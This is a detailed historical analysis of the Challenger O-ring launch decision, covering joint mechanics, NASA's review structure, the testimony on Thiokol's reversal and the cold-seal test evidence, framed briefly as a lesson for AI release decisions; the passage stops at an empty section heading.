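# The 1986 Challenger launch decision: ambiguous O-ring evidence, schedule pressure and lessons for AI release decisions

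## The booster joint, the launch rules and the people who decided

The Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff from the Kennedy Space Center in Florida on 28 January 1986, and all seven people aboard died. A joint in the right-hand booster rocket had leaked burning gas, which breached the shuttle's fuel tank. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the Utah company that made the booster motors, had advised NASA, the US space agency, not to launch in the cold that forecasters expected. Their managers then reversed the advice. Nobody that night could prove whether the cold would make the joint fail. An AI company deciding whether to release a new model may also face inconclusive safety evidence close to a fixed date.

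Most of the background comes from two accounts. *Report to the President* (1986) is by the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, an independent inquiry led by former Secretary of State William Rogers. *The Challenger Accident* is a chapter in *Power to Explore*, a history of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters. The chapter is much less critical of Marshall's managers than the Commission's report is, but the two accounts hardly differ on how the joint worked.

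### How a field joint seals

A shuttle had two solid rocket boosters, one on each side of the External Tank that fed the orbiter's engines. The motor inside each booster was a steel tube about 12 feet across and almost 116 feet long. Thiokol cast the propellant into four segments and sent them by rail to Florida, where crews stacked them upright. Each booster had three field joints, which were the joints that crews closed at the launch site.

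The upper segment ended in a tongue, called the tang, which fit into a channel, called the clevis, on the rim of the segment below, and 177 steel pins held the two together. Gas could still escape between the tang and the inner leg of the clevis, so a primary O-ring and a secondary one behind it sat in grooves that ran all the way around the joint. Both rings were rubber and a little over a quarter of an inch thick. Only a layer of heat-resistant putty separated them from the burning propellant.

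At ignition several things happen in well under a second:

1. The rings start out squeezed between tang and clevis. Rising gas pressure pushes on the putty, which acts like a piston on the air ahead of it.
2. That air drives the primary ring across its groove and into the gap between tang and clevis. Engineers call this pressure actuation, and the seal depends mainly on it.
3. Meanwhile the same pressure swells the motor case. The joint is stiffer than the walls above and below it, so the walls bulge and the tang and the inner leg of the clevis bend apart. This is joint rotation. (Thiokol's designers had expected pressure to press the two parts together.)
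4. The gap grows by as much as 0.029 inches at the primary ring and 0.017 at the secondary. It widens fastest 200 to 300 milliseconds after ignition and is fully open at about 600.

Ideally, the primary O-ring seals within the first 100 to 200 milliseconds, before the joint has opened much. If gas gets past it that early, the gas may still push the secondary O-ring into place. If the primary fails later, joint rotation may already have opened a gap too wide for the secondary to seal.

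Temperature affects an O-ring's resiliency, which is how quickly it springs back towards its round shape after being squeezed. The Commission found that a compressed ring at 75°F is five times more responsive than one at 30°F. A ring that responds too slowly can't follow the widening gap. A tight fit made the cold more dangerous. In the joint that failed, the gap before ignition probably averaged 0.004 inches, narrow enough to flatten the ring against all three walls of its groove. This left no space for gas to get behind the ring and push it. A warm ring would have sprung free as the joint opened, but a cold one tended to stay flat.

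Engineers who took apart recovered boosters looked for two kinds of damage, and they had found both on earlier flights. Erosion occurs when hot gas burns away some of a ring's rubber. It can happen to a ring that is sealing properly, typically where a hole in the putty directs a jet of gas at it. Blow-by occurs when gas gets past a ring before the ring seals, leaving soot or blackened grease behind. Unlike erosion alone, blow-by is direct evidence that a ring sealed late.

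### What failed on Challenger

Launch film shows a puff of grey smoke at the lowest field joint of the right booster 0.678 seconds after ignition. Eight more puffs, increasingly black, appeared by 2.5 seconds, roughly in time with the flexing of the boosters at liftoff. The cameras then recorded no leak for almost a minute. At 58.8 seconds a small flame appeared at the same joint and grew into a plume that hit the External Tank and a strut holding the booster to it. Hydrogen was escaping from the tank by 64.7 seconds. At about 72 seconds the lower strut came away, the booster swung around on its upper attachment, and the tank collapsed. Salvage crews later raised pieces from both sides of the joint with a large hole burned through them.

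The Commission could not tell what happened during the minute when no leak was visible. Either a small leak continued, or combustion debris plugged the gap until steering movements and high winds shook it loose.

The Commission blamed a design "unacceptably sensitive to a number of factors". Temperature, the sole cause in the popular account, was one of six, which also included the dimensions of the parts, the effects of reuse and the loads on the joint in flight. A strut near the point of failure widened the gap there by another 10 to 20 percent. Putty could hold gas pressure back from the primary ring for 500 milliseconds or more, by which time the gap had already done most of its opening. Ice may also have formed in the joint. Challenger had stood on the pad through about seven inches of rain, and according to a 1986 U.S. House committee report, water in the joint would have frozen and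 could have pushed the secondary ring out of its sealing position.

All six field joints had spots about as cold as the one that failed, and some had a similarly tight fit, but only one is known to have leaked. The investigators did not know whether the others were damaged. Even in hindsight, then, the cold made a failure much more likely but not certain, and the engineers who argued against launching had to do so without knowing the outcome.

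### Four levels and a certificate

NASA managed the shuttle on four levels. Level IV was the contractors. Level III was the project managers at NASA's field centers, which for the boosters meant Marshall, in Huntsville, Alabama. Level II was the program manager at the Johnson Space Center in Houston, and Level I was the Associate Administrator for Space Flight at NASA headquarters.

Before each flight, a certificate of readiness passed up through these management levels in a series of meetings called the Flight Readiness Review. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, each contractor first certified in writing that its hardware was fit to fly. Marshall's project managers reviewed that certificate and presented the result to their center's director. At Level II, each part of the program endorsed its own readiness. About two weeks before launch, the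 Associate Administrator chaired the final conference at Level I. Forty-eight hours before launch, a Mission Management Team took over, and it met again the day before launch. Officials at the top two levels encouraged people to report any new concerns between meetings.

The reviews could only pass up problems that people reported. According to *The Challenger Accident*, presentations were most detailed at the lowest level and grew more general at each step up, because more projects had to share the time. A problem that managers regarded as routine might reach Level I as a line on a checklist marked "closed out". For Challenger's last flight, 51-L in NASA's numbering, Thiokol signed its certificate on 9 January and the Level I review took place on 15 January. The Commission searched several inches of review paperwork and found no mention of O-ring trouble.

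A 1983 rule change had also reduced reporting between management levels. Marshall no longer had to tell Houston about problems in hardware for which it alone was responsible, with an exception for the most critical parts. The joint was one of those parts, so the exception should have covered it.

### Criticality, constraints and launch criteria

NASA graded hardware by the consequences of failure. Criticality 1 meant that a part had no backup and its failure could destroy the vehicle or kill the crew, while Criticality 1R meant that the consequences were as grave but the part had a backup. The field joint was first graded 1R because it had a second ring. In December 1982 it was regraded Criticality 1, after tests persuaded Marshall's managers that joint rotation could disable the second ring. Even after the change, most engineers at Marshall and Thiokol still believed that the second ring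 would work nearly all of the time, and some documents still listed the joint as 1R after the accident.

A launch constraint formally barred flights until someone had fixed a problem or shown it to be safe, and a waiver was a formal decision to fly anyway. In July 1985, Marshall imposed a constraint because of damage to a different booster joint, at the nozzle. Marshall's booster manager then waived the constraint flight after flight. The managers at Levels I and II did not know about the constraint or the waivers.

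Launch commit criteria were the written limits for launch day. Some were firm, while others were advisory and required only that managers discuss the matter, as with bad weather in the stretch of sea where ships recovered the spent boosters. No criterion covered the temperature of the joints. On the morning of the launch, an inspection team checking the pad for ice pointed an infrared thermometer at the boosters and got readings far below freezing. The team did not pass them on. Its leader, Charles Stevenson, told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that the readings had not broken any limit because there was none for that surface.

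### The people

Thirteen names recur in the testimony. Their posts in January 1986 were these:

| Name | Post |
|---|---|
| **Morton Thiokol (Level IV)** | |
| Roger Boisjoly | Engineer and O-ring specialist on the company's seal task force |
| Arnold Thompson | Supervisor, rocket motor cases |
| Robert Ebeling | Manager, ignition system and final assembly |
| Allan McDonald | Director of the motor project and senior company man at the launch site |
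| Robert Lund | Vice president, engineering |
| Joe Kilminster | Vice president, space booster programs; signed the readiness certificate |
| Jerald Mason | Senior vice president in charge of the Utah plant |
| **Marshall Space Flight Center (Level III)** | |
| Lawrence Mulloy | Manager of the booster project |
| Stanley Reinartz | Manager of the Shuttle Projects Office; Mulloy's superior |
| George Hardy | Deputy director, science and engineering |
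| William Lucas | Director of the center |
| **Levels II and I** | |
| Arnold Aldrich | Shuttle program manager, Johnson Space Center (Level II) |
| Jesse Moore | Associate Administrator for Space Flight (Level I) |

On the evening of 27 January, the Thiokol group in Utah held a telephone conference with Hardy and his engineers in Huntsville and with McDonald, Mulloy and Reinartz in Florida. Lucas ran the center but took no part in the call. He was not in the line of authority for a launch, which went from Mulloy to Reinartz, then Aldrich, then Moore.

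### Which temperature?

Accounts of the decision quote at least four different kinds of temperature, often without saying which. The main figures are these:

| Figure | What it describes |
|---|---|
| 18°F | Overnight low in the first forecast to reach Thiokol's engineers |
| 22°F and 26°F | Forecast low, and forecast air temperature for the planned 9:38 a.m. launch, as McDonald passed them on |
| 29°F | Predicted temperature at launch time, according to *The Challenger Accident* |
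| 36°F | Air temperature at the actual launch, 11:38 a.m., about 1,000 feet from the pad |
| 28°F, give or take 5 | Coldest point of the failed joint at launch, as investigators later estimated it |
| About 50°F | Side of the same booster that faced the sun, also an estimate |
| 25°F and 8°F | Infrared readings from the surface of the left and right boosters that morning |
| 55°F and 57°F | Average temperature of the propellant: Mulloy's figure on the night, and the lowest value in the Commission's later calculation |

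The air at liftoff was warmer than forecast, at least partly because the launch was delayed two hours to late morning. It was still 15 degrees colder than at any earlier launch.

Mulloy took the motor's lower limit of 40°F to refer to the propellant's average temperature, and Challenger was comfortably within that limit. McDonald thought this reading absurd. He said that such a large mass of propellant insulates itself, so several hours at 100 below zero would change its average temperature by only a few degrees. He was surely right that this average was a very poor guide to the temperature of a thin rubber ring near the outside of the case.

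Many later discussions say Challenger flew at 31°F. A University of Waterloo course text identifies that figure as the forecast for launch time, so it was a predicted air temperature, not the actual air temperature at liftoff or a measurement of the joint. The launch director, Gene Thomas, spoke in his testimony as though 31°F was also the temperature limit in the launch commit criteria. Because 31°F falls within the margin of error of the later estimate for the joint, a calculation that uses it as the joint temperature still starts from a reasonable number.

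Thiokol's engineers proposed a minimum of 53°F. *The Challenger Accident* presents this as an air temperature, but the chronology of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident gives it as the temperature of the O-ring itself, the lowest calculated for any previous flight. The difference matters because a ring that has sat through a freezing night can stay cold for some time after the morning air has warmed.

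## Testimony and documents from the night of 27 January 1986

In a teleconference with NASA on the evening of 27 January, Thiokol's engineers recommended a minimum launch temperature of 53°F. The company had withdrawn the recommendation by about 11 p.m. Nobody recorded the call. The surviving documents are the charts that Thiokol faxed to Alabama and Florida, the single page withdrawing the recommendation, and various people's notes, some written after the accident.

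The rest of the evidence is testimony. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986) questioned most of the principals in a closed session at Kennedy on 14 February, seventeen days after the accident. Eleven days later it heard McDonald and Mason again, in public. By then the accounts were no longer independent. Thiokol had put together its timeline by talking to everyone involved until they shared one version, and the Commission's staff had given all the witnesses a draft chronology. Most of the witnesses also had reputations to defend.

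Testimony like this can establish the order of events fairly well, because people with opposed interests mostly agree on it. It is also credible when a witness admits something that reflects badly on him. It is poor evidence of motives and of how many people in a room silently agreed, and even worse evidence of what someone would have done with information he never had.

### The afternoon, and a disputed first call

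At 12:36 p.m. (all times are Eastern), NASA called off that day's launch because of crosswinds. Mulloy asked the booster contractors whether anything would prevent another attempt at 9:38 the next morning. The replies he got half an hour later were about batteries and the steering system's fuel, not the joints.

NASA seems to have raised the question that started the argument. According to the chronology of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, at about 1 p.m. Lawrence Wear, who managed the motor for Marshall, asked Thiokol manager Boyd Brinton whether the company was worried about the forecast and what it had said about cold after 51-C. Brinton called Thiokol in Utah. At about 2:30 Ebeling gathered Boisjoly, Thompson and several others for an hour. He remembered them as adamant that the forecast temperature was far below anything in their data and below what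 they had qualified the motor for.

At 2 p.m., Moore and Aldrich met with the Mission Management Team. The team discussed how overnight temperatures in the low twenties would affect drains, eye-wash stations and the fire-suppression system, but nobody mentioned O-rings. Everyone was asked to call if a problem came up.

Ebeling reached McDonald in Florida at about 4 p.m. McDonald got him a better forecast and told him to bring in Lund, the head of engineering. He also asked for a recommended launch temperature, with reasons, and said this should be an engineering decision, "not a program management decision". He then began arranging a conference with Marshall.

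The first call took place at 5:45, without McDonald and without Mulloy, whom nobody could reach. The accounts of it conflict:

- Judson Lovingood, Reinartz's deputy, heard Thiokol recommend a delay.
- Reinartz, on the same call, heard questions that the right people needed to look into, and no recommendation.
- Mason, who was in another meeting at the time, said that his company had not yet reached any conclusion.
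- The Commission's chronology gives Thiokol's opinion as a delay until noon or the afternoon.

Lovingood is probably the best witness, because he acted on what he thought he had heard. At about 6:30 he telephoned Reinartz to say that they should not launch if Thiokol persisted, and he suggested warning Aldrich. He had also proposed that Lucas, Marshall's director, join the next call. Reinartz did not warn Aldrich, and accepted before the Commission that the decision had been his. At about 7 p.m. he and Mulloy went to Lucas's motel room and told him about the concern and the planned conference. Reinartz could not recall passing on the suggestion that Lucas take part. Lucas asked them to keep him informed.

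### The case for waiting

The main conference began at 8:45, half an hour late because the charts were slow to come through the fax machines. The Commission listed 34 participants, 18 from Thiokol and 16 from NASA. Some of the charts were handwritten, and the last pages arrived after the discussion had started. Mason later used this haste to play down the 53°F figure. He said the engineers were collecting data and drafting a recommendation at the same time, so they took the most conservative number available. McDonald, who was listening from Florida, thought the engineers sounded very sure of the number.

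Boisjoly made the central argument. He began with a chart that Thiokol had shown at NASA headquarters the previous August, which divided ignition into three periods. For the first 170 milliseconds, the secondary ring could very probably seal if the primary failed. Between 170 and 330 milliseconds the odds got worse, and after that the secondary ring probably could not seal at all. On a normal day the primary ring seated in the first period. Boisjoly's fear was that cold would delay it:

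1. A cold ring is harder. Boisjoly compared it to pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge.
2. It also shrinks slightly, and the grease around it thickens, so it starts with less squeeze and slides less easily.
3. It therefore takes longer to move across its groove and fill the gap, and hot gas erodes it for as long as it is moving.
4. If the delay runs past 170 milliseconds, the primary ring may be too damaged to seal and the secondary ring may no longer be able to.

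He cited 51-C, the coldest flight so far, as evidence that this had already begun to happen. He had inspected its boosters himself and found jet black grease behind the primary rings, over an arc of 80 degrees in one joint and 110 degrees in another.

Someone then asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, and he said he couldn't. He and Thompson had been trying since October to get better measurements of resiliency but did not have them. He could say only that the cold took the joint "away from goodness". Someone else, he did not remember who, pointed out that 61-A had also suffered blow-by, at 75°F. Boisjoly answered that the soot on 61-A was greyer and covered less of the ring, though for this he relied on a younger colleague who had seen that hardware.

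This was a weakness in the case, and the engineers knew it. They had a mechanism and one bad flight, but they could not give a temperature at which the joint would fail. Lund therefore recommended launching only when the O-rings were at 53°F or warmer, with the hour to depend on the forecast. He later told the Commission's investigators that Thiokol didn't know how far below 53°F it could go.

### How Marshall's managers answered

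Mulloy first asked for the recommendation of Kilminster, the Thiokol manager who normally gave him one. Kilminster said he could not recommend a launch against his engineers' advice. Mulloy then gave his own reading of the charts, which he described to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident at the February closed session.

He started from the 1982 regrading to Criticality 1, which he took as NASA's acceptance of a "simplex" seal, meaning one working ring in the worst case. He expected the primary ring to seal even if cold slowed it. If it did not, he reasoned that the secondary would seal because of the leak check done after assembly. That check blew gas between the two rings, which pushed the primary to the wrong side of its groove but pushed the secondary to the side where it had to seal. Any gas that got past the primary at ignition would then press the secondary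 tight before the joint rotated. That still left one working ring, the condition NASA had been flying with for three years. He concluded that nothing in Thiokol's charts changed the accepted rationale.

Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, saw that Mulloy was counting on the secondary ring even though NASA had regraded the joint because nobody could count on it. Mason and McDonald both answered, as most of the booster specialists probably would have, that the secondary ring was a backup only until the joint rotated. Thompson put the end of that period at 100 to 125 milliseconds. Another commissioner, Joseph Sutter, complained after two hours that he still could not tell whether anybody thought the secondary ring worked.

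The two sides were closer than the transcript suggests. Both held that one of the two rings had to seal within roughly the first sixth of a second after ignition. They disagreed about whether a ring at 29°F, the temperature Thiokol had calculated for launch time, would seal that quickly, which nobody had measured in a moving joint.

Mulloy also objected on procedural grounds that a 53°F limit amounted to a new launch commit criterion, which Thiokol was proposing on the eve of a launch after 24 flights without one. He gave this as the context for the most notorious remark of the night, usually quoted as "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?" He did not deny using some of those words, but he doubted that they had gone out over the line because he had met nobody outside the room at Kennedy who had heard them. He could not remember whether he had spoken during the caucus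 or later.

McDonald, who was in that room, instead recalled Mulloy complaining during the open discussion, straight after Lund's recommendation, about when they would ever fly. A staff investigator quoted the April remark to Mason, who had been in Utah, and asked how it had affected him. Mason replied that it hadn't made much difference. His answer suggests that he had heard the remark, but it is ambiguous because the investigator had supplied the words. It remains uncertain whether the managers who changed Thiokol's position heard the remark before they did so.

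There is no such doubt about Hardy's reply. When Reinartz asked for his opinion, Hardy said he was appalled, or "somewhat appalled" in his own version, and later explained that he meant Thiokol's interpretation of some of the data. He supported Mulloy's assessment but also said he would not recommend launching over Thiokol's objection. Witnesses from both organisations remembered him saying this. Thiokol could therefore have stopped the launch by repeating its objection, but Lund came away wondering what he had missed.

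Reinartz added that he had understood the motor to be qualified from 40°F to 90°F, which conflicted with a 53°F limit. McDonald agreed that this was the usual range but pointed out that the forecast was well below even 40°F.

### McDonald's remark about the secondary ring

Just before Thiokol left the line, McDonald made a comment that several listeners took to mean the opposite of what he says he intended. By his account, he said that cold was bad for both O-rings but worse for the primary, because the leak check had left it on the wrong side of its groove while the secondary was already in the right place. He says he added that Thiokol should consider this when choosing the lowest acceptable temperature.

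Hardy took McDonald's comment about the secondary ring as support for launching. Mulloy remembered McDonald urging Kilminster to consider a point Hardy had already made, that the secondary ring was in position to seal. Mason said McDonald had drawn his attention to the secondary ring, and named McDonald's comment as one of the two that led Thiokol to ask for a caucus.

McDonald told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that his comment about the O-rings was a "good news-bad news comment" and that he would be surprised if anyone had heard it as support for launching. The good news about the secondary ring was true at any temperature, while the bad news about the primary ring was specific to the cold. He also conceded that he had never said during the conference that he opposed the launch.

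Both sides could be reporting honestly. McDonald's remark contained a fact that favored launching and another that weighed against it, and he left his listeners to combine them. Hardy and Mulloy recalled it as a point about the secondary ring's good position. Mason remembered both parts, including McDonald's worry about the cold, but he gave the part that favored launching as a reason for the caucus.

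### Thirty minutes off the line

By most accounts, Kilminster asked for five minutes to confer. The Utah group muted its line at about 10:30 and kept it muted for about half an hour.

NASA probably did not explicitly order Thiokol to reassess. McDonald first told the Commission, on 10 February, that NASA had "directed" the company to do so, but by 25 February he was no longer sure whether NASA had asked or Thiokol had volunteered. Mulloy flatly denied giving any such direction, and Mason would not say NASA had given one either. Lund recalled only that Mulloy had asked Thiokol to consider some further thoughts.

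Four managers and about ten engineers were in the room. According to Boisjoly, Mason opened by saying that they had to make a management decision. Boisjoly and Thompson kept objecting. Thompson walked up the table, laid a pad in front of the managers and sketched the joint again, but stopped when he saw that he was not getting through. Boisjoly then showed photographs of the soot from 51-C and 61-A and argued that anyone could see the difference, but he gave up too. He said Mason then asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and "put on his management hat".

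Mason described the same half hour as a free discussion that turned up two reassuring points. First, the worst erosion Thiokol had seen on a field joint was 0.038 inches, and in tests a ring with about 0.125 inches cut out of it had still sealed. A slow primary ring could therefore suffer about three times the previous worst erosion and still seal. Second, the secondary ring was already in position. Mason said they had no data on how fast a cold ring would move, so they had to use judgment. He could see that the group would not be unanimous, so he held a final review with Lund, Kilminster and Calvin Wiggins, the head of Thiokol's space division, without polling the engineers. The four of them agreed to recommend launching.

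The physicist Richard Feynman, another commissioner, challenged the erosion argument. He suggested that the amount of rubber a ring lost might depend on the accidental shape of the hole through which gas passed in the putty. If so, losing a third of the tolerable amount on one flight did not rule out losing three times as much on the next. Mason replied that gas could pass the ring only until it had filled the small space beyond, which limited the damage, and that the rest was a judgment.

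It is hard to say how the engineers divided. Boisjoly was emphatic that no engineer made any statement in favour of launching, before or during the caucus. At the closed session Mason estimated that five or six engineers still had doubts at the end, and Lund guessed that about the same number thought it was acceptable to fly. These estimates do not really contradict Boisjoly, because both men were judging largely from people who had said little. Mason later named two of them, William Macbeth and Jack Kapp, as supportive, and Lund reported that Kapp had told him after the meeting that he would have made the same decision. Thompson believed that none of the two dozen people who worked for him would have disagreed with his objection, but most of them had not known that the question had come up.

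Feynman tried to clarify the engineers' positions by asking Lund to name his best seal experts in order. Lund named Boisjoly and Thompson first, then Kapp, then Jerry Burn. Boisjoly and Thompson had opposed the launch, Kapp had apparently supported it, and Lund did not know Burn's position. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident concluded that Thiokol's managers had acted "contrary to the views of its engineers". That is accurate for the two engineers who argued against launching and for the recommendation the whole group had supported two hours earlier, but the testimony does not establish what every engineer in the room thought at 11 p.m.

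### "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready"

Lund's change of mind mattered most because the 53°F recommendation had been his. When Rogers asked him about it on 25 February, Lund said that Thiokol had always had to defend its readiness to fly in earlier dealings with Marshall. On the night of 27 January the roles were reversed, he said, but he did not notice until several days later. "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready," he said, and "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work."

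Boisjoly similarly said that "we were being put in a position to prove that we should not ...". McDonald, who had sat through many readiness reviews, said that Marshall normally, and rightly, questioned him hard about trivial defects, and he had never before had to argue against launching.

The agreement among these three witnesses is weaker evidence than it would ordinarily be, because they shared a phrase they may have picked up from the astronaut Robert Crippen. At the closed session on 14 February, Crippen interrupted Mason to say that the philosophy of manned spaceflight had always been "Prove to me we're ready to fly", but that this time it seemed to have become "Prove to me we are not able to fly". Boisjoly testified later that morning and said that Crippen had got the tone exactly right. McDonald cited Crippen by name on 25 February. The same day, however, Boisjoly attributed the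 idea to a colleague who had been at the meeting, so it may already have been circulating at Thiokol.

Lund's version is the most valuable of the three because it explains his own decision in a way that reflects badly on him, but he arrived at that explanation afterwards. Mulloy and Hardy remembered no reversal. Hardy considered the discussion an ordinary technical one, in which all sides asked hard questions and nobody was prevented from speaking.

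Feynman noticed another problem with the task as the engineers understood it, which was to prove that the cold would make the joints fail. Only one of the six joints failed during the flight, so Boisjoly would have been wrong about the other five.

### Eleven o'clock, and the fax

Thiokol came back on the line at about 11 p.m. Kilminster said the temperature effects were a concern but the data were inconclusive, and read out reasons for going ahead. Reinartz asked whether anybody had a different view or further comment, and nobody spoke. Hardy asked for the recommendation in writing, and the conference ended at about 11:15.

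The silence after Reinartz's question did not show that everyone agreed. Boisjoly, in the room in Utah, disagreed with parts of what Kilminster read, but he had already made his case twice and believed that managers were entitled to hear an engineer out and then decide. McDonald, sitting across a table from Mulloy, was also unhappy. Neither man objected over the line. Mason admitted that he had not told NASA how his engineers were divided, though he thought anyone who had listened for two hours would have known there was disagreement. Hardy said he knew Boisjoly was worried but did not know how divided the engineers were. All the lines had been on mute during the caucus, so nobody at Marshall or Kennedy had heard Thompson and Boisjoly make their last attempt to argue against launching.

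The fax, signed by Kilminster, reached Kennedy at about 11:45. Mulloy read it aloud at the closed session. Its claims, in order, were these:

| Claim in the fax | What lay behind it |
|---|---|
| The O-rings will be 20 degrees colder than on 51-C | An error. Kilminster told the Commission that the figure should have been 25, which agrees with the calculated 29°F to within a degree |
| Temperature data are not conclusive for predicting blow-by past the primary ring | The blow-by on 61-A at 75°F |
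| Colder rings will be harder | Hardness measurements, which nobody disputed |
| Harder rings will take longer to seat | Boisjoly's main point. Thiokol had no figure for how much longer |
| More gas may get past the primary ring before it seats | Also Boisjoly's point |
| A ring can lose three times as much rubber as on 51-C and still seal | Tests on deliberately cut rings, in a joint that did not move |
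| If the primary ring does not seat, the secondary will | The argument that Mulloy had made before the caucus. Boisjoly and Thompson doubted it if the delay was long enough |
| Pressure will reach the secondary ring before the joint rotates | True if gas gets past the primary at once. Nobody had timed this at 29°F |
| The leak check has already moved the secondary ring to where it seals | Undisputed, and true at any temperature |
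| Thiokol recommends launching on 28 January | The agreement of four managers |
| 51-L will not be significantly different from 51-C | No separate evidence. 51-C had the worst blow-by of any flight |

The page states most of what Boisjoly had argued, that the rings would be colder and harder, move more slowly and let more gas through. It then relies on two margins, the thickness of the primary ring and the position of the secondary, to cover a delay that nobody had measured. The last line is the oddest, since the engineers had used 51-C as their warning.

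The fax also gave no minimum temperature. Arthur Walker, a physicist on the Commission, asked Mason whether 28°F would have made a difference. Mason answered that they had considered one specific condition and had not looked for a threshold. Thiokol had replaced a limit with a recommendation tied to a forecast, and the fax included no instructions for the launch site if the morning turned out colder.

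### McDonald's protest at Kennedy

McDonald had expected to sign the recommendation, as Thiokol's senior man at the launch site. He told Mulloy that he wouldn't, and that the signed recommendation would have to come from Utah. Newspapers later reported that his supervisor had overruled him, but McDonald denied this and said he had chosen not to sign. Mulloy said he knew of nobody asking McDonald to sign, and that Kilminster signed all the readiness paperwork in any case.

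During the caucus McDonald had disputed Mulloy's reading of the 40°F limit and had suggested waiting until late afternoon, when the air would be 48°F to 50°F. The others told him that NASA had considered this and rejected it because of poor visibility at one of the emergency landing sites across the Atlantic. He tried again after the conference ended. He said that if anything went wrong, he would not want to be the one explaining to a board of inquiry why they had launched outside the conditions the motor was qualified for.

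McDonald then gave three reasons for cancelling the launch: the O-rings, rough seas, and ice on the pad. The ships that recovered the boosters were in 30-foot waves and heading for shore. Mulloy and Reinartz told him that these were not his problems but that they would pass his concerns on in an advisory capacity. McDonald went to the other end of the building to wait for the fax.

### What Aldrich, Moore and the launch director did not hear

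When McDonald came back from the fax machine, Mulloy and Reinartz were on the telephone to Aldrich. He heard them discuss the ships, the likely loss of parachutes and other booster parts worth up to about a million dollars, and, briefly, ice. He assumed they had covered the O-rings while he was away.

Mulloy testified that he did not tell Aldrich about the discussion with Thiokol. He and Reinartz both explained that it was a Level III matter which they had resolved at Level III, and that it broke no launch commit criterion and needed no waiver. The argument about launch criteria is circular, because no criterion covered joint temperature. Aldrich understood that program rules required critical problems to go up to him and on to Level I, and the joint was Criticality 1. Donald Kutyna, an Air Force general on the Commission, asked Mulloy whether he would say nothing to an airline pilot after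 arguing with Boeing for two hours about whether the wing would fall off. Mulloy answered that he had told Reinartz and Lucas.

He and Reinartz spoke to Lucas at about 5 a.m. and showed him the fax. Lucas first told the Commission that he knew only that Thiokol had raised a concern. Under further questioning, he agreed that he had heard that morning that some people at Thiokol had initially recommended against launching below 53°F. He did not pass this on to Moore or Aldrich, because Reinartz had told him the matter was settled and because he was not in the reporting line. At about 8 a.m. Lovingood told Lucas's deputy, Jack Lee, that Thiokol had first said no and then yes.

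At least four senior people at Marshall knew of Thiokol's original recommendation before the launch, and several of them spent the morning near officials who did not. Aldrich recalled that he, Moore, Lucas and Reinartz were together in the same part of the control centre for five or six hours, apart from a break when he went to look into the ice. None of the Marshall men brought up the O-rings. When Rogers later asked Moore, Aldrich, the launch director Gene Thomas and the director of Kennedy, Richard Smith, all four said they had not known before the launch that Thiokol had objected.

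Officials differed in how sure they were that fuller information would have stopped the launch. Thomas was certain that, with that information, they would not have launched below 53°F. Lucas said he would have objected if he had known that nearly all of Thiokol's engineers opposed the flight. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident thought it highly unlikely that the launch would have gone ahead if the people deciding had known all the facts. Aldrich said he would have reviewed the question in detail at his own level, but could not say what the decision would have been.

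A 9 a.m. meeting on the 28th suggests that his caution was justified. Rockwell, which built the orbiter, was worried that ice from the launch tower might damage it, and its representative told Aldrich at the meeting that Rockwell could not assure him that it was safe to fly. NASA's engineers had calculated that falling ice would miss the orbiter, and Aldrich recalled that Rockwell described a small added risk it could not quantify but did not ask him to stop. He decided to proceed. The Commission found Rockwell's position ambiguous and the ice irrelevant to the accident, but it remarked that NASA again seemed to be asking a contractor to prove that a launch was unsafe.

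That objection reached Level II but did not stop the countdown. The O-ring objection would have been much firmer if Aldrich had heard it as Lund first put it, with a numerical limit and the contractor refusing to recommend launch. By midnight the contractor had reversed its position, and the objection would have reached him with a signed page from the contractor recommending launch.

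## What laboratory and ground tests had shown about cold seals

By January 1986 Thiokol and Marshall had run many tests on the booster seals. None measured what the two sides were arguing about, which was how quickly an O-ring at about 29°F would seal a joint that was opening. The main tests each covered part of the problem:

| Test | Ring temperature | Result | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
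| Plate test | 100°F, 75°F and 50°F | Ring kept contact at 100°F, lost it for 2.4 seconds at 75°F and for over ten minutes at 50°F | Gas pressure |
| Ground firings of four motors | 47°F to 52°F, calculated | No blow-by | Putty as it was in flight |
| Gas tests in a small rig | 30°F and room temperature | No leak detected | Hot gas, putty and a moving joint |
| Proof tests of motor segments | Hard rings standing in for rings at about 35°F | Rings sealed | Rings that were actually cold |
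| Tests of damaged rings | Apparently room temperature | Ring sealed with about 0.125 inches of rubber missing | Cold, and a moving joint |

### The plate test

Thompson's plate test produced the most alarming numbers. In 1985 Thiokol put a piece of O-ring in a groove, squeezed it by 0.040 inches, about as much as in a real joint, and then pulled the upper plate away at two inches a minute. Lund told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that the plate stopped 0.005 inches short of its position before the squeeze, so a ring that sprang back fully would still have been touching it. At 50°F the ring had not regained contact with the plate after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test.

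A booster reaches full pressure in about 0.6 seconds, so the ring at 50°F took at least a thousand times too long to recover. Recovery also took at least 250 times longer at 50°F than at 75°F. Feynman explained to the other commissioners that squeezed rubber recovers because its molecules are jostling, and cold slows the jostling, so the recovery time rises exponentially as the temperature falls. He thought recovery at 32°F would take longer than anyone would wait to measure it.

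The test results were hard to reconcile with the shuttle's flight record. Even at 75°F, the ring lost contact for four times as long as the motor takes to reach full pressure. If joints sealed only because the ring sprang back, shuttles should have leaked badly on ordinary Florida days, but 24 flights had returned safely. Hardy made roughly this objection to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, saying the results implied too slow a response at anything below 70°F to 80°F, which past flights did not bear out. He said Thiokol's use of these results had prompted his remark about being appalled.

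In a real joint, gas pressure forces the ring into the gap. The plate test had no gas, so it measured how well a ring could follow the metal unaided. That ability matters if the joint starts to open before pressure has seated the ring.

The plate's movement was not quite realistic either. It drew back about 0.035 inches, roughly twice as far as the gap at the secondary ring was later found to widen, but too slowly to represent the moment when the gap opens fastest. According to Thompson's figures, the metal surfaces separate at about 1.2 inches a minute at first, then at up to 10, and finally at 1 to 1.5.

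### How many milliseconds the ring had

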